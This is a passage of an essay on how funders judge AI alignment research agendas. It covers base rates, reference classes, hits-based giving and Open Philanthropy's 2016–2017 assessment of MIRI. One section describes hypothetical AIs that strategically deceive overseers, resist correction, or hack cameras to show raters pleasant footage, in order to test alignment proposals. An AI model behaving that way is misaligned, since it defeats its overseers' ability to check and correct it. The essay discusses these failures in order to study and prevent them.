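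Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained part of the reasoning behind MIRI's approach in a 2021 online exchange with Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher. Bensinger thought that most alignment researchers were struck by how many people had tried to understand intelligence deeply and failed. MIRI gave more weight to the base rate in other fields, where trying to understand a subject deeply had worked much better. This argument is itself an outside view, with science as the reference class, so anyone who uses it has to explain why a science like physics is a better comparison than AI.

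The bigger problem is that people remember the successes. Suppose 1,000 physicists each develop a detailed and convincing theory, and ten of them are right. Textbooks describe those ten, so a student could conclude that convincing theories tend to be true, even though 99 percent of them were false. Einstein's success shows that detailed reasoning can work, but not how often it does or whether a funder could have picked out his theory in advance.

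A funder needs to know how often failed agendas also had a convincing argument. If 90 percent of successful agendas and 60 percent of failed ones had one, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, and a convincing argument raises a theory agenda's chance of success from 19 percent to 26 percent.

Published papers are a selected sample too. A researcher who had worked on AI for the cooperative video game Overcooked said in a related discussion that they were not sure they would have predicted their own results when they wrote down the first version of the algorithm. The idea behind it had seemed strong, but so had the ideas behind several other papers where the first attempt didn't work. Another participant said that predicting a result becomes trivial once you know the paper's story.

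Steinhardt thought inside views were great for coming up with hypotheses but usually wrong on the particulars. For example, researchers had disagreed about whether larger models cope better or worse with inputs unlike their training data, and Steinhardt had wrongly guessed worse. Yudkowsky answered that neither result would have had any clear bearing on alignment. That may be true, but people who consider most experiments irrelevant give others few chances to check their judgement.

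### When easier approaches can't solve the problem

Another argument for ignoring theory's low success rate is that nothing else will work. Someone has to solve the hard part of alignment, which is making systems safe when they are much more capable than their overseers. If testing and adjusting current models can't do that, and theory might, then theory's poor record is no reason to switch to working on current models.

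Wentworth compares working on current models to trying to reach the moon by building gliders with ever longer range. Engineers could measure their progress every month without getting meaningfully closer to the moon. Wentworth does want experiments, but mainly to test a theory. Someone who wanted to build the first skyscraper would learn more from load-testing single beams and columns than from building taller and taller castles.

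Yudkowsky made a related complaint in 2021 that people like projects they know will succeed and lead to a publishable paper, and that this rules out real research from the start. If so, a category may have a high success rate because its researchers avoid hard problems. Suppose an evaluation agenda has a 46 percent chance of adoption and a 0.1 percent chance of solving the hard part, while a theory agenda has chances of 19 percent and 1 percent. A funder who ranks them by adoption will choose the evaluation agenda, even though the theory agenda is ten times as likely to solve the hard part.

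Even Thomas Woodside, who with Dan Hendrycks set out theory's poor record in deep learning, accepted this logic in the comments on one of their posts. Woodside agreed that anyone who thinks engineering will never make AI safe should work on theory, despite a very strong prior that theory will fail too. But Woodside thought that engineering could work, and that a usable theory, though it would give firmer guarantees, was unlikely to appear. The other commenter replied that theorists had predicted some failures before they showed up in real systems, and added that plenty of people already did engineering, which is a reason to fund some theory even if engineering might be enough.

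Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, break the case for MIRI's kind of theory into its parts. To make it a priority, a funder has to believe that AI safety matters, that the machine learning approach to safety is unpromising, and that at least one of these is true:

- Even an imprecise theory of rationality would help to align AI.
- Researchers can find a precise theory and use it to align AI.
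- Researchers can find a theory precise enough to predict how any agent will behave.

Critics have challenged each of these. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that MIRI's theories would always be imprecise, and that imprecise theories wouldn't help enough. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, suspected that good reasoning is too messy for a precise theory. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy thought that even a precise theory might require too many resources to use in a practical system. Nate Soares of MIRI, however, expected the work to help in a general way with many failures. Rice and Manheim also describe a more modest case for theory, that it is useful whether or not other approaches fail, but this gives a funder no reason to prefer theory to those approaches.

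Suppose a funder is 40 percent sure that the machine learning approach is unpromising and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that at least one of the claims in the list is true. If the two are independent, the whole case has a 4 percent chance of being right. Even if the funder were certain that the machine learning approach was unpromising, the chance would rise only to 10 percent. The failure of easier approaches makes a successful theory more valuable but no more likely. Theory's poor record is also evidence against the claims in the list, so the category rate still matters.

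### Testing an agenda by its intermediate results

A funder can find out whether an agenda is going well before a very powerful AI exists. The funder can check each step and pay for the next one only if the last one worked.

Suppose 80 percent of the agendas that will succeed pass a certain check, and 20 percent of those that will fail also pass it. Passing has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it raises a theory agenda's probability of success from 19 percent to 48 percent, slightly above that of an untested evaluation agenda. Failing lowers it to between 5 and 6 percent.

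Christiano described a way to run such checks on paper in 2021. The researcher proposes a way to train an AI, then looks for a plausible story in which the AI ends up strategically deceiving people and resisting correction, which Christiano calls "egregious misalignment". The researcher rejects the proposal after finding one such story, or a plausible story in which the AI can't compete with less safe ones. The researcher then tries to fix the proposal or thinks of a new one.

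For example, an AI could predict what the cameras would show after each possible plan, and people could rate the videos. But if the AI understands the world better than the raters do, it might choose a plan that hacks the cameras to show something pleasant. The next proposal therefore gives the raters AI assistants to point out what they missed. But training may have produced a model of the world too complicated for the assistants to interpret, in which case they couldn't find out what the AI knows about events off camera.

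Another proposal is to train only models of the world that people can understand. Christiano's story of how it could fail involved an AI that simulates the world atom by atom. He then noticed that this was impossible, because the computer would have to simulate itself in full detail. A version of the story with a less detailed but still alien model held up, so the proposal failed anyway. The method tests the failure stories as well as the proposals, which is a good sign.

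Christiano gave a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding a strategy for which nobody can come up with a plausible story of egregious misalignment. This estimate doesn't cover whether the strategy would work in a real system or whether AI companies would use it. He didn't expect a proof of safety, and he thought the practical work would eventually require far more resources than the theory. He also said that his optimism came largely from intuition, and that there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that no big theoretical insights were coming.

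Of the three measures of success, completion is the closest match to the estimate. If a surviving strategy had an even chance of working in practice, the chance of a decisive result would be about 12 to 25 percent. If the strategy had a one in ten chance of working, the chance of a decisive result would be 2.5 to 5 percent. The researchers may also fail to find a bad story simply because they lack imagination.

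Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to work on problems like these. It earlier studied how to get an AI to report what it knows, such as that a burglar has tampered with a camera. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes this work as sensible philosophy but reports trouble turning it into experiments on current models. ARC now tries to estimate how a network behaves from its internal numbers, at least as well as one could by running it on a sample of inputs. A method that doesn't rely on samples could be very useful, because a model might cause a catastrophe so rarely that no sample would include one.

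Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, describes its progress in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling for simple networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure, and ARC doesn't fully understand how to handle that structure in even one non-trivial case. Winer writes that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC has also spent very little time on real-world data or on what the AI should be aligned to.

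A funder should probably give ARC some credit for the result on random networks, but not much, because an agenda that will fail on trained networks could easily have produced it. ARC has also opened a contest for outsiders to improve on its algorithms. This is a useful check, but it covers random networks, where the method already works. Progress on structure would be much stronger evidence. ARC's returning executive director is excited about the agenda's chances but calls it an ambitious bet in *Returning to ARC* (2026).

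ARC's change of agenda is a problem for this way of judging research. A funder who agreed on checks with ARC in 2021 would have had to replace many of them by now. Good researchers change direction when they learn something, but if they also choose the new checks, they may choose ones they already expect to pass.

### Whether the authors are too confident

People who write detailed arguments for an agenda tend to believe them too strongly. In 2021 Wentworth gave the whole plan a better than even chance of working in time, guessing that human-level AI was perhaps 10 to 15 years away. Wentworth also expected that within about five years the field would know which questions to ask and have the tools to answer them. Those five years are nearly over, and Silva's count of about eight conference papers on agent foundations in 2025 gives little sign of such a change, although Wentworth left open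 whether anyone else would adopt the new approach.

Yudkowsky's record is also mixed. Ben Garfinkel reviewed it in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) and found that the older beliefs had turned out wrong, while the unresolved ones seemed overconfident in hindsight. Yudkowsky has cited as a success his prediction, made by 2008, that superintelligent AI would be able to solve protein folding, though AlphaFold 2 did it with far less than superintelligence. He has also admitted that he was surprised by how simple a design was enough for AI systems to generalize. These examples don't settle much, since critics and supporters can each pick the ones that suit their case.

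Experts who study the same argument also disagree. In the year Christiano gave his estimate of 25 to 50 percent, Yudkowsky praised him as one of the few people with foundational ideas but said those ideas were all wrong. A funder who relies on detailed arguments has to decide which expert to believe.

A funder could collect better evidence by asking every applicant to list intermediate results, with a date and a probability for each, and asking independent reviewers for their own probabilities. The funder would then score all the agendas, including quietly abandoned ones. If an author gave 20 separate results a 70 percent chance each, about 14 should come true. If only eight did, the author was almost certainly overconfident.

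The funder can correct for overconfidence fairly easily by shrinking the author's estimates. It would be worse if the agendas with the best arguments succeeded no more often than others in the same category, because the funder would then do just as well using only the category's success rate. If they did succeed more often, the funder could use the size of the difference to work out how far a good argument should move the estimate.

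## The case for funding a spread of unlikely agendas

A funder can use both a category's track record and an agenda's own argument to help estimate the agenda's chance of success. Even with a perfect estimate, the funder would still have to decide which agendas are worth funding, and the one most likely to succeed may be a poor choice.

Suppose two agendas cost the same. One has a 60 percent chance of a result worth 5, in whatever unit the funder uses, and the other has a 10 percent chance of a result worth 100. The likely agenda is worth 3 on average and the unlikely one 10. Twenty unlikely agendas would produce two successes on average, worth 200 in total, while twenty likely ones would be worth only 100 even if they all succeeded.

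The unlikely agenda is the better choice if its true chance of success is above 3 percent, so the funder can overestimate that chance threefold and still choose correctly. But the funder may also overestimate the value of success. If the true chance is 5 percent and the true value is 50, the unlikely agenda has an expected value of only 2.5. The funder also has to tolerate bad luck, since 20 independent agendas with a 10 percent chance each have a 12 percent chance of all failing.

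### Hits-based giving

Holden Karnofsky called this approach "hits-based giving" in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy. Five years earlier, he had warned donors not to take large, rough estimates literally. In the 2016 essay, he suggested that much of the best philanthropy probably fails, and that a few enormous successes make up for the rest, as in venture capital. The foundation was therefore open to work with a more than 90 percent chance of failing. Karnofsky considered a $1 million grant with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths as good as one of the same size that was certain to prevent 500.

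Karnofsky's evidence came partly from history. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research on farming in poor countries that many people credit with starting the Green Revolution. The philanthropist Katharine McCormick was reportedly the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky admitted that nobody knew how many projects had failed for each such success. But he argued that the examples didn't come from a huge pool, because each donor would have been on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists interested in their issue. Each donor on that list may still have funded many projects that failed.

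Under this approach, a funder can back an agenda without strong evidence, a high chance of success or the agreement of most experts, though Karnofsky would have considered it a bad sign if no expert agreed. He also wanted few people to make each decision, because a compromise among many is usually defensible but seldom extraordinary. His ideal grant went to someone with an unusual approach, on the advice of a trusted staff member who knew the field deeply and already had answers to the obvious objections. A funder who scores every application for feasibility, as UK AISI did, would presumably give many such agendas lower scores.

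Karnofsky also advised looking at the worst plausible outcome. This matters for alignment because some safety research also makes AI systems more capable. If the unlikely agenda did harm worth 8 whenever it failed, its average value would drop from 10 to 2.8, slightly less than the likely agenda's.

He accepted that hits-based funders would often look overconfident and sometimes be overconfident. To guard against this, he wanted them to admit their doubts, study the case against their ideas and follow ordinary ethics. A funder could have all of these good habits and still pick bad projects.

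### How heavy tails change shrinkage

The shrinkage rule seems to be a problem for this approach because it cuts the highest estimates the most. In the earlier example, where the standard deviation was 10 for true values and 20 for reviewers' errors, a score of 90 became 58. On a scale with no upper limit, a score of 200 would become 80.

That cut makes sense if true values follow a bell curve, since a true value of 200 would be 15 standard deviations above the average. Suppose instead that one proposal in 100 is worth 200 and the other 99 follow the bell curve. A score of 90 still becomes 58, because a proposal worth 200 would almost never score so low. But a score of 200 now stays at about 200, because a review is extremely unlikely to overrate an ordinary proposal by that much.

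*Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (2019), by the economist Eduardo Azevedo and three colleagues, shows the same effect with realistic numbers. In an A/B test, a company shows a change to some of its users and compares them with the rest. Using a heavy-tailed prior close to the one they estimated for Microsoft's search engine Bing, the researchers found that the company should shrink small measured gains heavily towards the average and the largest ones hardly at all. A bell-curve prior would have shrunk every gain by the same proportion.

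However, heavy tails are a reason to take an extreme estimate seriously only when the funder's way of estimating is fairly accurate and rarely produces extreme errors. Bing's tests average over millions of users, so their errors follow a bell curve closely. A reviewer who guesses the value of a theory of agency could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. If one review in 100 mistakenly gives an ordinary proposal a score of 200, then a score of 200 is about equally likely to be mistaken or correct, and the best estimate of the proposal's value drops to 125. A big number is even less reliable in Karnofsky's back-of-the-envelope estimates, where the error grows as fast as the claimed value.

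### Many small bets or a few large ones

Heavy tails also affect how many ideas to try. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) examines how a company should divide a fixed number of users among tests of new ideas. It finds that many small tests are best when most of the gains come from rare, very large successes, and a few large tests when most come from typical ideas.

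The dividing line depends on the tail coefficient, α. The chance that an idea's value exceeds some large number x is roughly proportional to 1/x^α, so a lower α means a heavier tail. Values ten times as large are 1,000 times as rare when α is 3, but only about 14 times as rare when α is 1.15.

Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) proved the exact result in a working-paper version of *A/B Testing*. It assumes that all ideas come from the same distribution, that the average idea does more harm than good and that α is above 1. The company launches an idea only if its expected value after the test is positive.

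- If α is below 3, the company should test every idea. If it also has few enough users, it should give every test the same number.
- If α is above 3 and the company has few enough users, it should test only some of the ideas and divide all the users among those.

A rough argument explains why the line is at 3. A test with n users has a typical error proportional to 1/√n. Suppose the company launches only ideas that score at least five typical errors above average. It will then catch nearly every idea whose true value is more than about seven typical errors above average. Adding up the value of those ideas gives

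value of a test ∝ n^((α − 1)/2)

If α is 2, the exponent is 1/2, and replacing one test with two half-size tests multiplies the total value by 1.41. If α is 4, the exponent is 3/2, and the same change multiplies the total by 0.71. If α is 3, the total stays the same.

The researchers estimated an α of 1.15 for Bing's main measure of whether searchers found what they wanted. The average test had about 20 million users, and a test with 1 million would have captured 75 percent as much value. Testing 20 percent more ideas with the same total number of users would have raised the gains by about 18 percent. But they estimated α at about 3.8 and 4 for two measures of long-run use, which Bing's engineers considered more important, so the best strategy depended on the measure of success even within one company.

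Azevedo and colleagues warned against applying the Bing figures to very different settings, such as programmes against poverty. Nobody seems to have estimated α for alignment agendas, and it could easily differ depending on whether the outcome measured is adoption or decisive success. Agendas are also harder to test on a small scale. A test on a twentieth of the users still tests the whole idea, but a twentieth of a two-year grant would pay two mathematicians for about five weeks, which is too short to learn much about their theory.

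The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI safety and related work, comes fairly close to the strategy of many small bets. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the fund has historically given about $6 million a year in 100 to 200 grants of $5,000 to $200,000 each.

### Paying for a pilot

A funder can often learn more about an agenda before paying for all of it. Suppose an agenda costs 10 and has a 10 percent chance of a result worth 60. Its average result is worth 6, so funding it outright loses 4 on average. If a pilot costing 1 would reveal whether the agenda will work, the funder has a 90 percent chance of stopping there and losing 1, and a 10 percent chance of going ahead and gaining 60 − 10 − 1 = 49. The average gain is then 0.1 × 49 − 0.9 × 1 = 4.

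No real pilot is that accurate. If 80 percent of the agendas that will succeed pass the pilot, along with 20 percent of those that will fail, the average gain drops to 1.2. If 40 percent of the failures pass, the funder loses 0.6 on average. Using the pilot is better than funding nothing only if fewer than a third of the failures pass.

A very low success rate for a category doesn't by itself rule out small grants in it. But the pilot has to be good at catching failures, because most of the agendas tested will fail.

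Some agendas are too early for any pilot. *Why I funded PIBBSS* explains a donor's $25,000 grant to PIBBSS, which helps researchers from other fields work on AI safety. In the comments, PIBBSS's co-founder Nora Ammann described a gap between having a new idea and having enough evidence for other people to take it up, which she wanted PIBBSS to fill. She was optimistic about theory, but had seen many intriguing theories fail because they weren't connected to anything testable.

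Adam Scholl, another commenter, couldn't imagine Darwin, Carnot or Shannon describing their work as depending much on quick feedback from the systems of their day. PIBBSS's research director, Lucas Teixeira, agreed that important new theories often involve unusual kinds of evidence, but would have been surprised if Carnot and Shannon hadn't benefited from the practical advances around them. The disagreement matters to a funder because requiring every agenda to pass a cheap early test would exclude agendas that can't be tested that way, which a funder can judge only by the prior and the argument.

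### When agendas fail together

Spreading money over many agendas helps most when they fail for different reasons. Five agendas with independent 20 percent chances of success have a 67 percent chance of producing at least one success. The five might instead all depend on one assumption that has a 40 percent chance of being true, with each agenda independently succeeding half the time if it is. Each agenda would still have a 20 percent chance, but the chance of at least one success would be only 39 percent.

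| Number of agendas | Chance of any success if independent | Chance of any success with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 30% |
| 5 | 67% | 39% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% |

If all the agendas depend on the shared assumption, the chance that at least one succeeds can never exceed 40 percent, however many the funder adds. A sixth agenda of the same kind would raise it by only 0.6 percentage points. An agenda with half the chance of success, 10 percent, that did not depend on the assumption would raise it by 6 points. An agenda from a category with a poor record can therefore be a better addition than one from a category with a good record.

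Independence between agendas matters only if the first success is worth much more than later ones. The five agendas produce one success on average whether or not they are independent, so if every success added the same value, the funder would have no reason to prefer independent agendas. The first success probably does matter most for a decisive result, since solving the same part of alignment twice adds little. For tests of model behaviour, a second good test may be nearly as useful as the first.

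Agendas from different categories can still fail for the same reason, because different methods can share an assumption. Many current methods, for example, rely on the AI being unable to outsmart its overseers. A funder who backs a monitoring project and an evaluation project may see both fail if that assumption is false. A better way to check for this is to list the assumptions behind each agenda and look for ones that recur.

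Funders can also fail together. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that the next wave of money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) depended on two companies going public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, noted in November that Anthropic had since done so, but suspected that several major funders were still heavily exposed to the value of AI companies. If there were a 10 percent chance that a crash would stop the funding of all five independent agendas before they finished, the chance that at least one succeeds would drop from 67 to about 60 percent. One person whose comments Chen included thought this might not matter much, because money for AI safety might be worth far less after a crash.

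### What companies would pay for anyway

A funder also has to consider what would happen without the grant. If an AI company would probably have paid for the same work, the grant adds little, however well the work goes. For the agenda with a 60 percent chance of a result worth 5, a grant adds only 0.6 on average if there is an 80 percent chance that a company would fund it anyway. A grant to the unlikely agenda still adds 9 on average if there is a 10 percent chance that someone else would fund it.

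In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about better ways of using human feedback in training, and 19 were about interpretability. Nine covered safety evaluations, two covered safety by design, and none covered multi-agent safety or AI control. The count excluded unpublished work, so the researchers also considered whether each kind of research would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful.

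They expected companies to keep neglecting three areas:

- Research on "model organisms", which are AI systems that researchers deliberately build to misbehave so they can study them. Companies might fear bad publicity, new regulation or legal liability.
- Multi-agent safety, because it is hard to say which company is to blame when several AI systems cause harm together.
- Safety by design, because it is long-term work that doesn't fit companies' shorter-term priorities.

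These predictions are more than two years old. In Arb Research's review for 2025, safety by construction still looks neglected, but multi-agent work no longer does. The review covers the whole field, so it doesn't show whether companies' research has changed. It also lists 22 papers and posts on AI control. Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to take up control if outside researchers showed that it was promising. If they were right, an outside funder could have done a lot of good by paying for the first demonstrations, and much less by paying for the same research later.

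Newer evidence on who funds what is patchy. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 and that investors have put about $268 million into safety startups. Investors want a return, so they will probably favour safety work that customers will buy. The study also found only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, which gets about 37 times as much scientific attention as that sum would predict. A likely explanation is that companies and universities pay for much of this work through salaries, which grant records leave out. If so, another interpretability grant may be easier to replace than those records suggest.

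The PIBBSS donor used this kind of reasoning. The donor thought the basic research PIBBSS supports had a low chance of paying off, but that AI companies and other programmes neglected it and it might be critical if the easier approaches failed. The donor also worried that PIBBSS was moving towards mainstream interpretability, and admitted that the grant probably made only a limited difference because PIBBSS already had a large budget. Coefficient Giving is looking for neglected work on a larger scale through *Project Tailwind*, which invites founders to take on AI safety problems "that no one owns".

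But other funders may have rejected an agenda because it is bad. Karnofsky warned in his Open Philanthropy essay that a funder who backs exciting projects that nobody else wants, without understanding them deeply, will tend to collect projects that others turned down for good reasons. Neglect raises the value of a success but is also some evidence that success is unlikely, so the funder should find out why others said no.

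### What a low success rate shows

A hits-based funder should expect most grants to fail, but most grants would also fail if the funder were picking bad agendas. When a review put the success rate of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants at 30 to 40 percent, one reader found this disappointing but thought it might reflect the right amount of risk. Another's first reaction was that the results were so good that the fund must be taking too little risk.

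A reader in the same discussion worked out when a failed grant could raise an outsider's estimate of a funder's grants. Suppose the funder makes only one kind of grant, and the outsider thinks three kinds are equally likely: "golden tickets", which have a 10 percent chance of being worth 100 and otherwise fail, "sure things", which are always worth 1, and "duds", which never produce anything. The outsider's estimate of an average grant is then about 3.7. One failure rules out sure things and raises the estimate to 4.7. Further failures make duds more likely, and after six in a row the estimate is 3.5, lower than where it started.

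So a failure is good news only if sure things are worth much less than the average of golden tickets and duds, and only for a while. The reader also doubted that real grants were so all-or-nothing, because an organisation that can be useful in many ways should have some moderate successes along with any huge ones, so repeated failure would be bad news.

To tell bold funding from bad funding, a reviewer needs to know how large the successes were. If two funders each succeed with two grants out of 20, but one's results are worth 100 and the other's are worth 5, the first has produced 20 times as much value with the same success rate. A review should therefore have a separate class for extreme successes, since a single grant could account for 99 percent of the value and still count as only one success.

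Even the sizes of the returns are hard to interpret. Another reader imagined expecting the best 20 percent of grants to produce 80 percent of the value, but finding they produced only 50 percent. The returns might be less heavy-tailed than expected, the funder might be rejecting the outliers, or the funder might have been unlucky. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to follow up the rejected applicants too. If some of them had huge successes elsewhere, the funder was probably selecting for safe-looking work. A funder could also choose a few grants by lottery and check whether the grants it picked itself did better.

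Funders could make the comparison easier by recording each grant's estimated chance of success, and the value of a success, before the work starts. A bold funder's grants should succeed about 10 percent of the time when it gives them a 10 percent chance, and more often when it gives them a 30 percent chance. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a response to Karnofsky's essay, suggested a study of this question and offered $1,500 for doing it. Manifund's *Trace* now collects public records of AI safety grants, which could serve as the list of cases, though someone would have to find out what happened to each one.

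Judging a funder by outcomes alone may take too long. If a funder estimates that each grant has a 10 percent chance of success, 29 grants in a row would have to fail before the record was less than 5 percent likely under that estimate. For an estimate of 1 percent, it would take 299 failures, and Arb Research's review found only about 70 agendas in the whole field. Reviewers could learn sooner by looking at why agendas failed. A failure caused by a risk that the funder had named and accounted for is consistent with bold funding. If the cause was a flaw that an informed reader could have found in the proposal, the funder probably made a mistake.

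## Which category an agenda belongs to

A run of failures looks bad only if similar work usually succeeds, so a funder who judges by past records has to decide which work is similar. Most agendas fit several categories. A proposal to work out how an AI should reason about itself could be compared with other theory, other safety research, other basic science, or the team's own past work, if it has any. If these categories have different success rates, each gives the funder a different prior.

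### The reference class problem

A life insurer wants to know the chance that a 60-year-old customer who smokes and runs marathons will live to 80. Suppose 45 percent of 60-year-old smokers and 85 percent of 60-year-old marathon runners live that long. The insurer would like the rate for smokers who run marathons, but has records of only four. If it keeps adding details, such as her job and her parents' health, she will eventually be the only person in the group.

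Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Probability theory determines how the rates are related. For example, the rate for all smokers must be the weighted average of the rates for smokers who run marathons and smokers who don't. But it doesn't determine which rate the insurer should use for this customer.

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that this problem affects other definitions of probability besides frequency within a group, including versions of the view that probability is a degree of belief. People often treat it as a problem only for the frequency definition. Hájek thought part of the puzzle goes away if every probability is conditional on something. A 45 percent chance given that she smokes doesn't conflict with an 85 percent chance given that she runs marathons, but the insurer still has to set one premium.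 *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise argues that calling a probability a degree of belief doesn't settle which facts should constrain it.

In principle, a funder should estimate an agenda's chance of success from the success rate of past agendas that share all its known details. Usually there are none, so the funder has to choose a broader category. Two funders who choose different categories can both calculate correctly from accurate records and still give the same agenda very different chances.

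### Dewey's assessment of MIRI's theory

Open Philanthropy ran into this problem when it judged MIRI's research in 2016. Four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, and eight outside academics reviewed five recent results that MIRI had sent. The programme officer Daniel Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The foundation concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential compared with other research it could support. It granted MIRI $500,000, after considering $1.5 million a year.

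MIRI (2016) acknowledged that the reviews were generally negative, and *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) called them a very valuable record of how experts responded. But MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed, whether or not it had made real progress. If it was right, the reviews were weak evidence about whether it had made progress.

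In 2017 Dewey, who led the foundation's work on technical AI safety, published his own assessment of what MIRI calls "highly reliable agent design". He defined this as work that tries to describe the basic parts of reasoning and decision-making in a complete, principled and theoretically satisfying way. The research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, divides it into four topics:

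- Realistic world-models: how an AI can learn about a world that contains the AI itself.
- Decision theory: how it should choose when others can predict its choices or run copies of it.
- Logical uncertainty: how it should assign probabilities to mathematical facts that it can't afford to work out. For example, it might give each digit a 10 percent chance of being the next one in a very long calculation of pi.
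- Vingean reflection: how it can trust a more powerful successor whose reasoning it can't simulate.

If all of this worked, researchers could combine the pieces into a full description of an AI that pursues a goal in the world, though the description would ignore how much computing power the AI would need. As Dewey understood the argument, people who design advanced AI without such a description will make many mistakes, and even small ones could be catastrophic.

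Dewey thought the theory had roughly a 25 percent chance of applying to advanced AI systems. Given this, and that few AI researchers supported the theory, he estimated about a 20 percent chance that it would significantly help people build aligned AI if it matured and they did little other alignment research. But he expected other research to provide much of the same help, so he lowered the estimate to around 10 percent, which he considered the right number for funding decisions.

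In the last step, Dewey thought something else would make the theory unnecessary in half the cases where it would help on its own. All these figures assume that the research reaches a high level of maturity. If MIRI had a one in three chance of getting that far, the theory's chance of ever helping was about 3 percent.

Much of Dewey's doubt came from the category's track record. He found no case in which someone had used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system (one derived from a few basic rules) to explain a problem in the system, fix it, or prevent it by design. The closest work was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, and it didn't seem to have helped with real systems. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered this a much weaker argument for MIRI's approach than such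 a case would have been.

A finding of no successes is hard to use without knowing how many people tried. If we add ten cases at the 31 percent rate from the invented record to the observed attempts, the prior is 24 percent after three failed attempts and 8 percent after 30. Dewey thought the most likely explanation for a lack of successes was that the approach isn't very promising, but he acknowledged that too few people may have tried it.

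He also gave a lot of weight to outside opinion, especially that of the technical advisers. He thought a promising theory should have won more strong supporters among AI researchers, even if it didn't appeal to most people. He considered whether they were ignoring MIRI because it was outside academia and wrote in an unusual style. MIRI's decision theory had few supporters among professional philosophers, but the handful he knew to have studied it seriously had convinced him that it was a big step forward. He had no comparable group of enthusiasts for the rest of the theory. Academics had also adopted other MIRI ideas, such as building AI that accepts correction, so style couldn't be the whole explanation.

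Dewey weighed this against the judgement of MIRI's own researchers, who had been writing in depth about the alignment problem since 2001, when hardly anyone else was. He thought it would be a mistake to give only a 1 percent chance that they were closer to the truth than he was. Their record is another reference class. They did well at spotting an important problem early, but that may not carry over to solving it with mathematics.

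Even at 10 percent, Dewey was excited to support some of this work. Few other funders or researchers were likely to take it up, MIRI could use the money straight away, and more research would help show whether the theory could apply to real systems. But he thought MIRI was already about the right size for this work, and that other safety research did more to bring new people into the field.

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy nonetheless gave MIRI a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years. The main reason was that an outstanding machine learning researcher had given a very positive review to "logical induction", MIRI's result on logical uncertainty. The outside academics hadn't assessed that result in 2016 because MIRI hadn't written it up yet. On balance, the foundation's advisers were still sceptical. The review was good evidence of MIRI's technical skill, but weaker evidence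 that engineers would ever use a theory of this kind.

### Soares's appeal to another class

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, replied to Dewey's assessment in the comments. He agreed that AIXI had limited influence, but thought this was partly because it combined ideas the field was already using. He gave Shannon, Turing and Bayes as clearer examples of useful basic theory, and referred Dewey to an earlier essay, *MIRI's Approach*.

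That essay, published by MIRI (2015), uses chess to explain the idea. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a calculating machine couldn't play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly if it had enough power to search every continuation. Practical programs had to cut the search short, and it took another 46 years for one, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion. But someone who didn't know about searching a tree of moves wouldn't have been ready to write a good chess program. The essay also credits Turing and Church with a theory of computation that came before computers, and Kolmogorov with the foundations of probability.

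Dewey and Soares largely agreed about what had happened to AIXI but disagreed about which past work MIRI's theory resembled. Dewey compared it to complete descriptions of AI systems, and he knew of no successes among those. Soares compared it to basic theory, which has several famous successes. Dewey also described MIRI's work as one kind of basic science, and he credited basic science with an outstanding record that included Maxwell, Einstein, Nash and Turing. But he thought the narrower class of complete AI descriptions was a better guide.

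The boundaries of that narrower class are debatable. Shannon described a perfect chess player and ignored the limits of real computers, much as MIRI wanted to do for agents in general, and practical chess programs use a reduced version of the search he described. If Shannon's work counts, Dewey's class has at least one clear success. But Dewey could reasonably leave it out, because chess has fixed rules and an obvious goal, and Shannon gave a procedure rather than a set of axioms.

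A different problem with Soares's class is deciding what counts as one case. According to *MIRI's Approach*, philosophers and mathematicians who tried to formalize uncertainty kept running into paradoxes for hundreds of years before Kolmogorov succeeded. If the whole problem counts as one case, that is one success out of one. If each attempt counts separately and there were 50 serious attempts, the success rate is 2 percent. The rate per attempt is more useful to a funder, who pays for attempts, but it can't be calculated from a list of famous successes.

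### What became of the two approaches

In 2017, MIRI turned most of its attention to a new research programme, most of which it kept private. The programme looked for a way to build AI that could be aligned, without using standard machine learning as the basis. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether the theory was flawed, the subject was too hard or MIRI had carried out the work badly. His judgement applied to this programme and not to highly reliable agent design, which MIRI continued to research on a smaller scale.

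In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI made policy and communications its top priorities and wrote that alignment research had made little progress compared with what was needed, "including at MIRI". Its team working on the theory of agents left at the end of June 2024 to continue independently. That December, MIRI (2024) described progress as far too slow to prevent disaster, though it still supported some alignment research. According to MIRI (2025), technical research was its main focus only until about 2022.

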